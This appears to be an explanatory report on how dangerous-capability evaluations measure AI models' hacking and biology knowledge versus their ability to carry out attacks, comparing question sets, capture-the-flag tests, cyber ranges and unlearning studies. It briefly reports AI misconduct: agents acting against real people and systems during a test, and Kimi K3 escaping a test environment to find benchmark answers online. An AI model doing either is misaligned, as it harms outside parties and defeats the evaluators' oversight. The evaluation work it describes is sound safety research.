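# Knowing about attacks and carrying them out: what dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models measure

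## Describing an attack and carrying one out

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model could do, or help someone do, something that causes serious harm. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that publishes much of the evidence, looks for misuse mainly in chemistry, biology and hacking, where the harm could be very large. The result is usually a percentage, but the percentages measure different things. In some evaluations the model answers exam questions about hacking, while in others it has to break into a computer. A model can do very well at answering the questions and badly at breaking in.

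AISI opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government says AISI tests leading models before and after release, and that AI companies use its findings to strengthen their safeguards. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have also jointly evaluated the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Developers test their own models, and private evaluators such as the security company Irregular also run tests. The results inform release decisions. OpenAI, for example, has a "Critical" threshold for hacking, which a model reaches if it can break into well-defended systems by new means when given little more than a goal.

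Evaluators try to make a model's abilities easy to observe. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes the conditions of its hacking tests as deliberately permissive, with some safety filters off and access to the open internet. A score from such a test therefore describes the model without its full protections, rather than the product the public uses. The score also doesn't measure how often the model would attack somebody unprompted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI might fail, distinguishes that tendency from ability, following earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues.

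### Answers and outcomes

In a knowledge test, evaluators ask the model questions and score its answers. SecEval, one of the question sets in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), has more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions across nine areas of security. In a task test, evaluators place the model in a working environment, give it a goal and score the outcome, regardless of how well the model could have explained its method.

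The most common task-based test of hacking is capture-the-flag, or CTF. The model connects to a deliberately vulnerable server where the designers have hidden a string of characters, called the flag, and scores if it recovers the flag. A cyber range is much larger. It simulates a network of many machines, and an attack on it requires a long series of linked steps.

Evaluators' labels do not always follow this division. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* groups question sets and CTFs together because a computer can mark both. The institute also has models write laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) and grades the protocols on a ten-point scale. The model still produces a document, so this exercise belongs with the knowledge tests, even though the institute later checked some of the protocols in a real laboratory.

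A language model on its own only produces text. To attempt a task, it needs a scaffold, the software that lets it run commands, use tools and keep notes. The scaffold is one part of elicitation, in which evaluators use prompts, tools and computing budget to bring out a model's best performance. Some evaluations score a person instead of the model, to measure uplift, which is how much having the model improves that person's results. The AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, measured uplift by comparison with existing tools such as internet search.

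A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that someone can abuse, and an exploit is the working code or the actions that abuse it. The public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list catalogues known software vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is called a zero-day while the software's maker does not know of it and an N-day once it is public. A patched system has the updates that remove its known vulnerabilities, and a hardened one also has defences that make any remaining flaw difficult to use. Test designers often instead freeze a system at an old version whose flaws are already public, which makes it a stale environment.

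### Three gaps

Suppose a small museum keeps a valuable watch in a glass case. The lock on the case is a common model with a design fault, and a trade magazine has printed an article on how to open it. Nell, an apprentice locksmith, has read the article closely and could pass a written exam on it.

Someone who has read an article about picking locks may still fail to open an old lock. The article tells her to press lightly, but not how lightly, and her lock is stiffer than the one in the photographs. She needs tacit knowledge, the skill that comes with practice and that written instructions convey poorly. She also needs to notice what went wrong on the first attempt and change something on the second. Similarly, an AI model that can describe an attack may fail to make it work on a vulnerable target. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, the model has to deal with tools that fail and error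 messages that no textbook mentioned.

The same gap appears in biology. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that by 2025 the best models exceeded its PhD-level baseline on difficult biology questions by up to 60%. When AISI asked models to design plasmids, the circular pieces of DNA that genetic engineers use, they could find the necessary sequences in online databases but struggled to finish a design. For example, they joined the sequences in the wrong order. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the laboratory support that a PhD researcher can give.

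Now suppose that Nell masters the old lock but finds that the museum has fitted the maker's replacement part, so the method in the article no longer works. This is the gap between an old, vulnerable target and a current, patched one, and more practice with the article will not help her. She has to find another fault in the lock, discover that the repair was incomplete and adapt the method, or find a way in that doesn't involve the lock.

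A thief who can open the case that holds a watch must also get into the building, find the right room, get past the guard and get out again. If a door that was open at noon is locked at six, she needs another plan. A complete attack likewise requires many steps to work. If an operation has 32 steps, as one of AISI's ranges does, and an attacker succeeds at each step 95% of the time, the chance of getting through all of them without a failure is 0.95^32, or about 19%. At 99% per step, it is about 72%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real steps are not independent and an attacker can often retry. They do suggest why a small gain in reliability on single steps can produce a large gain on whole operations, and why a model that looks nearly perfect on isolated exercises may still rarely finish an attack.

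A test can cover just one of these gaps. A test range of old, weakly defended machines requires a model to complete a whole operation but not to find a new flaw. A test on a single current program may require the model to find a new flaw but not to carry out the rest of an operation. The gap between old and patched targets also applies more to computing than to biology, because no update can stop a published laboratory technique from working.

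Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model averaged 100% on isolated challenges in network attack and in vulnerability research, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI has since reported that the same model got through a hardened network that AISI had simulated. "Hardened" evidently covers a range of difficulty, so readers need to know what defences each target had.

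### What failure on a patched target can show

A patch is meant to stop a published technique from working. If a model tries that technique on a patched system and fails, the patch has worked, but an observer has so far learned very little about the model.

Some invented numbers illustrate this in Nell's case. Suppose that, with the magazine article, a master locksmith opens the old lock 90% of the time and a beginner 5%. A beginner then fails 95% of the time and a master 10%, so a failure is nine and a half times as likely if the person is a beginner, which is fairly strong evidence that they are one. On the repaired lock, with only the article to go on, both fail nearly every time, so the ratio is close to one and a failure is very little evidence of who is a beginner.

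Failure on a patched system can be informative. If evaluators gave the model plenty of time and good tools, and skilled people had broken into the same system under the same conditions, the failure is evidence against the model's ability to discover new attacks or adapt known ones, but not against its ability to apply what is already known.

A fully patched system can still be insecure if a password is exposed, so a model that gets into one may have found a new vulnerability or just a password. Both results are useful to know, but they demonstrate different skills. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

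Old techniques can still do harm because many organisations do not patch their systems. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026 and noted that none of the weaknesses involved were new. A test in an outdated environment may be quite realistic for a target that is years behind on its updates.

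### From chat questions to simulated networks

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AI Security Institute, April 2026) says that the institute's tests have moved since 2023 from chat-based probing to capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), and then to simulations of attacks with many steps. Mahmoud Ghanem, speaking for the institute's cyber team in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), gave a slightly different account. He said that many evaluations in 2023 used graded questions and answers, but that the team largely skipped that stage. It often had only a short time with a model before release, so it wanted tests that a computer could mark, and a computer can mark a CTF by comparing two strings.

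The team commissioned its own CTFs first and adapted public ones later. Public CTFs already have a human baseline, because hundreds of people have played them. For the same reason, their solutions are all over the internet and may end up in a model's training data. This is called contamination, and it makes the task partly a test of memory. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes CTFusion, a benchmark whose developers detected 71 cases of memorisation and found that success fell by 29% once they removed them, in its table of research on AI hacking agents.

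Ghanem had other complaints about CTFs. Most ran only on Linux servers. Their networks were flat, so every machine could reach every other, and they contained few false trails. Hardly any had realistic monitoring, although avoiding detection was the first thing Ghanem would have wanted to check. Ghanem also called much of the work in a real intrusion "incredibly boring", and people who design puzzles for human players leave it out. AISI therefore began to build ranges from scratch, with several operating systems and separate zones that an attacker has to move between.

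Meanwhile, models were getting better at CTFs. They completed 9% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and about 50% two years later. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. Models took longer to succeed at complete operations. According to a summary of the Trends Report by techUK, a British trade association, leading models still struggled with realistic challenges that required success at several stages. Mythos Preview then became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company that AISI thought would take a human about 20 hours.

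That network was weakly defended, and AISI had planted the vulnerabilities itself. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had got through a range with stronger defences and no planted vulnerabilities. Before that, AISI had paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after some agents acted against real people and organisations during a test in July. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

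### False alarm and false reassurance

A reader who ignores the gaps can go wrong in two directions. One is to conclude from a high score on a knowledge test that the model can carry out attacks, which is a false alarm if the model would fail at the bench, as Nell did. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which tries to connect test results with levels of risk, says question sets are useful for tracking a model during development but may not, on their own, reflect an attacker's more advanced skills. Task tests can also raise false alarms when the solutions have leaked or the target is far weaker than anything an attacker would care about. He and colleagues conclude that CTF-style tests tend to overestimate real-world ability.

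The other mistake is to conclude that a model is safe because it failed a task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, since a better scaffold or more training might turn a failure into a success. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities of one common type on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A different team then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

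Evaluators sometimes knowingly accept results that understate what a model can do. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps results comparable from year to year. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and expects that performance would improve further with more. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI also wanted its December results to be read as "a floor, not a ceiling".

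Barnett and Thiergart's argument has a limit, because there would be little point in running hard tests if no failure could count as evidence of inability. A failure after serious elicitation, on a target that a skilled person can beat, should lower estimates of the model's ability, though not necessarily to zero. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, limited testing leaves uncertainty, not proof of a hidden dangerous ability.

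## Question-and-answer tests and how well they predict performance

A knowledge test takes little work to run because nobody has to build a network for the model to attack. Whether a high score predicts success in an attack depends partly on what the questions cover. In the best-known security tests, most questions cover the contents of published documents.

### What the questions ask

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, hacking and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 questions, each with four possible answers, that cost more than $200,000 to develop. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget, lists a smaller, later version with 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on hacking and 408 on chemistry.

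WMDP measures dangerous knowledge only by proxy, because a public test full of real weapons knowledge would itself be dangerous. The question writers worked out how someone might prepare an attack, then asked about what that person would learn along the way, closely related topics, or single components. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team dropped any that a specialist considered sensitive. To score a model, evaluators show it a question and record which of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability. The model answers without reasoning at length or looking anything up. Random guessing would score 25%.

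Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. They add that a high-scoring model is "not necessarily unsafe", because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps.

Language models wrote most of the multiple-choice questions in the three main security tests. For *CyberMetric*, Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2024) fed GPT-3.5 more than 100,000 pages of standards, books and research papers and had it write ten questions for every 8,000 tokens. Other models then flagged doubtful answers, and human experts spent more than 200 hours checking them. Some questions had two right answers, and others were out of date, such as one about which web server was most widely used (Apache in 2015, Nginx by 2024). The team estimated that 2–3% of the final 10,000 questions still had faults of this kind.

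*SecEval*'s developers used GPT-4 in a similar way and gave it textbooks, official documentation and industry standards to work from. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) reports that a SecEval question can have more than one correct option, which makes guessing harder.

*CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) focuses on threat intelligence, the study of who attacks whom and how. It combines about 2,500 multiple-choice questions, nearly all drafted by GPT-4o and checked by people, with several analysis exercises. In one exercise, the model reads a description of a known vulnerability and assigns it to one of more than 900 categories of weakness. In another, it reads a report on an attack, with the attackers' name removed, and has to name the group responsible. Security analysts do this kind of work every day, but the exercises still count as knowledge tests because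 the model only has to produce the right label. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) explains that CTIBench's successor, AthenaBench, continuously takes new material from live databases. Its questions should therefore be harder to memorise.

Multiple-choice questions can also cover practical skills. *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (2025) presents a test covering 345 points of knowledge from career guides for security experts, including programming and the use of operating systems. But a model can pick the right command from a list without having to run it or deal with the result.

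Two biology tests have questions that are closer to laboratory work. LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2024, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions about reading papers and figures, searching databases, correcting protocols, and handling DNA and protein sequences. Models may decline to answer for lack of information, so the scoring can distinguish those that do from those that guess. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology experiments, many with an image, and the respondent has to select every correct statement. Dozens of virologists contributed questions and deliberately included tacit knowledge.

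Even when a written question asks what went wrong, answering it is easier than working out a problem in a laboratory, because the question's author has already noticed the problem and picked out the relevant evidence.

### Scores with little room left to rise

Tihanyi and colleagues gave 80 of their CyberMetric questions to 30 volunteers and told them to answer without help. People with security experience averaged 72% and beginners 47%, while GPT-4o scored 96%. Two people with no experience scored 88% and 84%. The researchers became suspicious, learned that both had used GPT-3.5, and excluded them from the study. With a chatbot's help, they had roughly matched the best human experts on the exam, but that is no reason to think they could have broken into a computer.

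By 2024, CyberMetric already left little room to measure improvement. On its 2,000-question version, GPT-3.5 scored 88% and GPT-4o scored 91%. In October 2025, GPT-5, a far stronger model, scored 87% on a selection of 4,500 questions. These scores suggest that the test can no longer measure most of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5. They do not suggest that GPT-5 knows less, since the selections differ and GPT-3.5 may have had an advantage from writing the questions.

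CTIBench scores have flattened too. GPT-4 answered 71% of its multiple-choice questions correctly in 2024, and GPT-5 answered 73% in 2025. But when sorting vulnerabilities into categories, GPT-4 scored 72% and GPT-5 only 61%. A different prompt or a different way of extracting the answers could account for the drop, since OpenAI's models are unlikely to have lost that much knowledge in between. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of security tests, takes its title from this problem.

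The Virology Capabilities Test was much harder when it came out in April 2025. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions from their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and outperformed 94% of the experts. A score of 44% on one test can therefore be more impressive than 90% on another, so readers need a human score for comparison.

### Models that took both kinds of test

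*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, which the Spanish robot-security company Alias Robotics published in October 2025, combines the three security question sets with several kinds of task. It concludes that knowledge of security "does not imply attack and defense abilities". According to its summary, models scored about 70% on knowledge questions, but 20–40% in attack-and-defence contests and 22% on tasks involving robots.

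Only four models have scores for both the question tests and the hacking tasks. Two are the company's own models, alias0 and alias1. The others are GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best results on capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) but has no knowledge scores, and DeepSeek-R1 has only knowledge scores. In the table, the average is the simple mean of the four knowledge scores, and Cybench is a set of fairly difficult CTFs that AI companies often use. All figures are percentages.

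| Model | SecEval | CTIBench questions | CTIBench categories | CyberMetric | Knowledge average | Cybench | Cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias0 | 78 | 75 | 74 | 88 | 79 | 14 | 30 |
| alias1 | 72 | 73 | 74 | 89 | 77 | 31 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 70 | 73 | 61 | 87 | 73 | 28 | 60 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71 | 67 | 63 | 88 | 72 | 10 | – |

Every model shows a large gap between its scores on knowledge tests and on Cybench. The gap is much smaller on an easier set of 23 CTFs, of which alias0 and alias1 solved 67%, GPT-5 58% and Qwen3-32B 45%. Its size depends heavily on the difficulty of the tasks, and a sufficiently easy set of CTFs would have eliminated it.

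The 20–40% is the share of machines on which a model beat its opponent in contests between two teams. The teams receive identical vulnerable machines, and each has 20 minutes and two agents, one to attack the opponent's machine and one to defend its own. In contests on ten machines, alias1 beat GPT-5 on two, tied on four and lost on four. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it won on three, tied on five and lost on two. Because ties don't count as wins, two excellent hackers of equal skill might both have a success rate of zero.

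A companion study gives a more useful number, the share of attacks that worked. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches of 15 minutes with Claude Sonnet 4 on both sides. Attackers got into the opposing machine in 13 of 46 cases (28.3%). Twelve matches were draws, and only one team took full control of its opponent's machine. But the attackers had only 15 minutes, and a defending agent was trying to close the holes while they looked for them.

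The figure for robots rests on one model, alias1, which solved 6 of 27 challenges. It mostly solved the simpler ones, such as those involving default passwords. CAIBench attributes the failures to training data that contained little about the specialised software robots use. If that explanation is right, alias1 failed partly because it lacked knowledge about robots, and the result is poor evidence of a gap between knowing about attacks and carrying them out. The question sets have no section on robots, so they cannot show whether alias1 lacked that knowledge.

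CAIBench also reports that the right combination of model and scaffold can improve results by up to 2.6 times. This figure comes from contests on two of the easiest machines, in which alias1, running in the company's own scaffold, competed against other companies' coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The winning total uses alias1's best scores from four contests, whereas each competitor took part in only one. Averaged over its contests, alias1 took 69.6% of the available points, compared with 42.6% for each of the two closest competitors, a ratio of about 1.6. Because the model and the scaffold changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from each. Barnett and Thiergart's GPT-4 Turbo example, in which the model stayed the same, is much better evidence that scaffolds matter.

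### Percentages and rankings

Subtracting 31% from 89% does not give the gap between alias1's knowledge and ability, because the two scores are on different scales. A model that knows nothing scores about 25% on a four-choice test by guessing, but guessing flags on a CTF would score close to 0%. If a model scores 70% on the four-choice test and guesses at random whenever it does not know, it knows (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 60% of the answers.

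A CTF may also require several pieces of knowledge at once. Suppose it requires five, and a model has an independent 80% chance of knowing each. The model will know all five only 33% of the time (0.8^5), so it would score about 80% on questions and 33% on such CTFs even if it applied everything it knew perfectly. This could explain part of the observed gap without any special difficulty in turning knowledge into action.

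Comparing rankings rather than percentages avoids the problem of scale. If knowledge scores predict performance, models with higher knowledge scores should also rank higher on tasks. The order in CAIBench by average knowledge score is alias0, alias1, GPT-5, Qwen3-32B. On Cybench it is alias1, GPT-5, alias0, Qwen3-32B, so the top model on knowledge falls to third. On the cyber ranges GPT-5 comes first, followed by alias1 and then alias0, the reverse of their knowledge order.

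Four models are too few to conclude much from. Knowledge scores and Cybench scores rank the same model higher in four of the six possible pairs, and 9 of the 24 possible orderings of four models would match at least that well. The ranges are even weaker evidence, since there are only ten of them and GPT-5's lead over alias1 may be a single range. These results are compatible with a moderate relationship between knowledge and performance, or with none.

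The table shows fairly clearly that the question tests fail to separate strong models. GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B are half a point apart on average knowledge before rounding, yet GPT-5 solved nearly three times as many Cybench challenges. All four models score within two points of each other on CyberMetric, while Tihanyi and colleagues found that a single model's score could vary by three or four points between runs. Of the two models from the same company, alias1 scored slightly lower than alias0 on average knowledge but solved more than twice as much of Cybench.

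Knowledge scores would probably predict task scores quite well across models ranging from very weak to very strong. A model that scored 25% on CyberMetric, for example, would be unlikely to get far in a CTF. Knowledge scores are least useful for comparing the most capable models, whose release decisions matter most.

The gap on CTFs also shrank quickly. In July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had solved 94.1% of the challenges in the hard variant of Cybench, at a cost of $1.16 per solved challenge. The best model in CAIBench had scored 46% in October 2025. Some of the increase may come from differences in the test set-ups, but scores on Cybench were clearly approaching the maximum, as they had on CyberMetric. The October 2025 figures for the gap between knowledge and execution therefore describe older models.

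The same study shows that a low task score can be misleading. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused every challenge before trying any commands. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% after refusing 90.6% of its runs, so it evidently succeeded in every run it did not refuse. Neither score is much evidence of what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

Models with similar knowledge still performed differently on longer tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* examined an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot and found that it did well on isolated technical tasks but less well than the best closed models on the hardest evaluations. Irregular thought the difference was due more to reliability than to basic security knowledge. The stronger models kept track of long operations, recovered from setbacks and turned partial progress into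 a result. Multiple-choice tests don't measure these abilities.

A more direct measurement would test the same model on each technique twice, first with a question and then with a task. None of the tests described here does this, and separate totals don't show how often a model can describe an attack but not carry it out. Suppose that a model can describe 77 out of 100 techniques and carry out 31. If it can describe every technique that it can carry out, there are 46 that it can describe but not carry out. But it might carry out some techniques that it describes badly, as people often do with skills they have learned by practice. If it can carry out all 23 of the techniques that it can't describe, it can carry out only 8 of those that it can, and the number that it can describe but not carry out rises to 69. The questions and tasks in these tests also cover different material, which makes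 the totals even harder to compare.

### Taking the knowledge away

Researchers can also test how much a model relies on what it knows by removing some of that knowledge and testing it again. Li and colleagues tried this with Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), a method of unlearning, or training a finished model to lose particular knowledge.

CUT begins with two prompts, one describing the model as a novice at some subject, such as penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission), and the other describing it as an expert. Subtracting the model's internal activity under the expert prompt from its activity under the novice prompt gives a direction from expertise towards ignorance. The researchers then trained the model so that hazardous texts would push its activity in that direction, while its activity on ordinary Wikipedia text would stay the same. Training reduces L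 = L_forget + α × L_retain, where L_forget is small when hazardous texts produce novice-like activity, L_retain is small when ordinary texts produce the same activity as before, and α sets the balance between them.

CUT worked well on the question tests. Yi-34B's score fell from 76.3% to 30.9% on the biology questions and from 45.8% to 29.2% on the hacking questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to check whether the answers could still be recovered, and these did only slightly better than chance. However, CUT was not very precise, and in a smaller model, Zephyr-7B, it also removed much of the harmless knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

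Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions from the public test because they were too sensitive, and used them to check whether WMDP is a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge. Models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. The paper cites this as evidence that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use, but the experiment shows only that scores on one set of questions predicted scores on another. No model attempted a task in biology or hacking, so the experiment can't show how much practical ability the models lost through unlearning.

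Developers can also filter out the hazardous texts before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers at EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and elsewhere did this for biology and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining text. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge and were slow to acquire it when the researchers trained them further on 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt.

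A model that has not memorised a fact may be able to find it with a search tool. This weakens the more reassuring half of Li and colleagues' argument, that a model with a low score probably can't help with an attack. For example, Kimi K3 drew attention in August 2026 for getting out of a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

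Moonshot left material related to cyberattacks out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, because it did not want a freely downloadable release to push the limits of what such models can do. It also trained a version with that material and compared the two on tasks instead of questions. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

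*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test in more detail. It used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Moonshot had traced the growth of this ability during training to security texts in the general training data and to security exercises in the later stage, when the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

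Removing the security material therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away fewer than ten of the 57 points by which Kimi K3.1 Pro had improved on Kimi K3 (from 33.3% to 90.5%). Even that small effect is uncertain. Moonshot's three percentages, and the 85.7% it measured for a rival model from DeepSeek, all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (7, 17, 19 and 18). If the test did have 21 tasks, the two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro differed by two tasks, which chance could easily produce.

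The drop also doesn't isolate the effect of recall, because Moonshot removed exercises as well as texts, leaving the released model with less practice in security and fewer facts. The test also supplied the source code and a hint, so a model could succeed by reading the code carefully, whether or not it remembered anything about the flaw. The test is therefore a reasonable imitation of an attack on open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Missing knowledge might hurt a model's performance more when the target's workings are secret.

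Kimi K3's earlier results had suggested a stronger dependence on training material. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that, in a joint British and American government evaluation, K3 failed to run its own code in any of 41 tasks involving the part of Chrome that executes JavaScript. The strongest models in the comparison succeeded in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation, based on a US official's accusation that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocks advanced requests about hacking, so those outputs would have contained few examples of exploits, and K3 could have learned general skills from them without learning to attack.

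The rise from 33.3% to 81% is evidence against a strong version of that explanation, because Moonshot deliberately left security material out of the new training. General coding practice seems to have caused much of the improvement. But Moonshot built the new model on Kimi K3, which had already learned whatever its own training data contained about security, so the experiment does not show how well a model could attack software if it had never read about attacks.

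## Tests on known vulnerabilities in old software

Many task tests use outdated software with real vulnerabilities that people have already found, published and fixed in newer versions. This gives every model the same target, but a model may have read about the flaw during training, and its score is weak evidence of what it could do to an updated system.

### Why evaluators freeze the target

Evaluators test every model on the same version of a program because otherwise they couldn't tell whether a difference in scores came from the models or from changes to the program. Using a fixed version also lets them check beforehand that the task is possible. For *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) checked 40 vulnerabilities in web applications by setting up each application and carrying out the attack themselves, which typically took 5 to 24 hours of work.

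*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tests models on finding, triggering and repairing flaws. Some of the flaws come from software environments so old that today's AI agents can't run in them without extra preparation.

Success is easy to check when the target software doesn't change. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 vulnerabilities that Google's automated testing service had found in 188 open-source projects. For each one, the model receives a short description of the flaw and the program's source code from before the fix. It has to produce an input, such as a malformed file, that triggers the flaw. The evaluators run this input on two compiled versions of the program, one from just before the fix and one from just after. Both versions contain a checking tool that crashes the program when it misuses memory. The model succeeds if its input crashes the vulnerable version but not the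 fixed one, because an input that crashes both has triggered some other flaw.

This check doesn't need a human or AI judge. An input counts only if the updated program runs it without crashing, so no successful input in CyberGym would work against a system that has the patch.

The check also scores some of the most worrying results as failures. During the first evaluations, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed fixed builds. The researchers tried these on the latest versions of the programs, and 35 still caused crashes. They traced the crashes to nine previously unreported vulnerabilities, which had been in the software for at least 969 days on average.

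### With and without the description

A model that can exploit a flaw only after reading about it should fail when the public description is withheld. Fang and colleagues tested this in *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), using a GPT-4 agent and 15 known vulnerabilities ("one-day" is another name for N-day). The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) within five attempts when its prompt included the CVE description, but only one (7%) when it didn't.

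The results seem to show that GPT-4 could follow directions to a flaw but could not find one, although the agent may also have had other help. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, list web search among its tools, so it could have found published exploit code.

Zhu and colleagues made the same comparison with their 40 web vulnerabilities, all rated critical and published in May or June 2024. Their agents ran on GPT-4o and succeeded if they achieved any of eight outcomes, such as logging in as the administrator, copying secret data or taking the site offline. In the "zero-day" setting, the researchers told the agent how to reach the application and which outcomes counted as success. In the "one-day" setting, they also gave it the vulnerability's description from the US government's vulnerability database.

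The paper is inconsistent about the results. Its summary gives a best score of 13%, while its results section gives 13% without the description and 25% with it. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on hacking agents, tracks CVE-Bench scores over time in an appendix and lists the best scores as 10% without the description and 12.5% with it. Whichever figures are right, the description helped these agents much less than it helped the agent built by Fang and colleagues.

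One of the three agents did better without the description. It had less information, but it was free to attack any flaw and sometimes found an easier one than the one described.

Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *AXE*, varied the information given to agents in finer steps. Existing agents that could only interact with the running application exploited 4 of CVE-Bench's 40 vulnerabilities. A single agent that also had the source code, the type of flaw and its location exploited 7. With the same information, a team of separate agents for planning, reading the code and carrying out the attack exploited 12 and failed on the other 28. Dividing up the work therefore added more successes than the extra information did.

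Scores have since become much higher. *CyberEvolver*'s appendix lists 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, on 34 of the 40 tasks, without the description or the source code. A newsletter by Doroshenko gave 93.1% for GPT-5.5 in June, with one attempt per task. Taken at face value, these scores mean that strong models no longer need the description that helped GPT-4 so much.

However, GPT-5.3-Codex's score comes from the original version of CVE-Bench, which had faulty grading. In a 2025 audit of several AI benchmarks, Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that the benchmark gave credit for one kind of attack whether or not the attack had worked. According to *CyberEvolver*, correcting this would have cut the best score from about 57.5% to 12.5%. *CyberEvolver* also reports that in tasks involving WordPress, the grader could count the site's own start-up activity as a successful attack.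 Even if its score were inflated by 45 points, GPT-5.3-Codex would still be far ahead of the GPT-4o agents, so much of the improvement is probably real.

It is harder to rule out that a model learned about the vulnerabilities in training. They had been public for about 20 months when GPT-5.3-Codex was tested. Even when the prompt omits a vulnerability's description, the training data may still contain it, and a model that recognises an application and its version may use what it learned about the flaw. For a recent model, the "zero-day" setting may therefore only test whether it can exploit a known flaw without being given the description.

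### A browser engine with its defences on

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and a much harder target than a typical web application. It uses 41 flaws reported since 2024 and leaves V8's usual defences on, including a sandbox, a closed-off area of memory meant to contain the damage if something goes wrong. The model receives a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It then has 300 turns, each consisting of some reasoning and one action.

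Lee and Brumley object to tests that treat a crash as a successful attack, so their scoring has five tiers. The model has to reach the faulty code, trigger the flaw, gain control of memory inside the sandbox, gain access to memory outside it, and run code of its own choosing. Automatic checks confirm each tier. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each tier in at least one of three runs. Every model except Claude Mythos Preview was publicly available.

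| Model | Reached faulty code | Triggered flaw | Control inside sandbox | Access outside sandbox | Ran arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 (in OpenAI's Codex) | 41 | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
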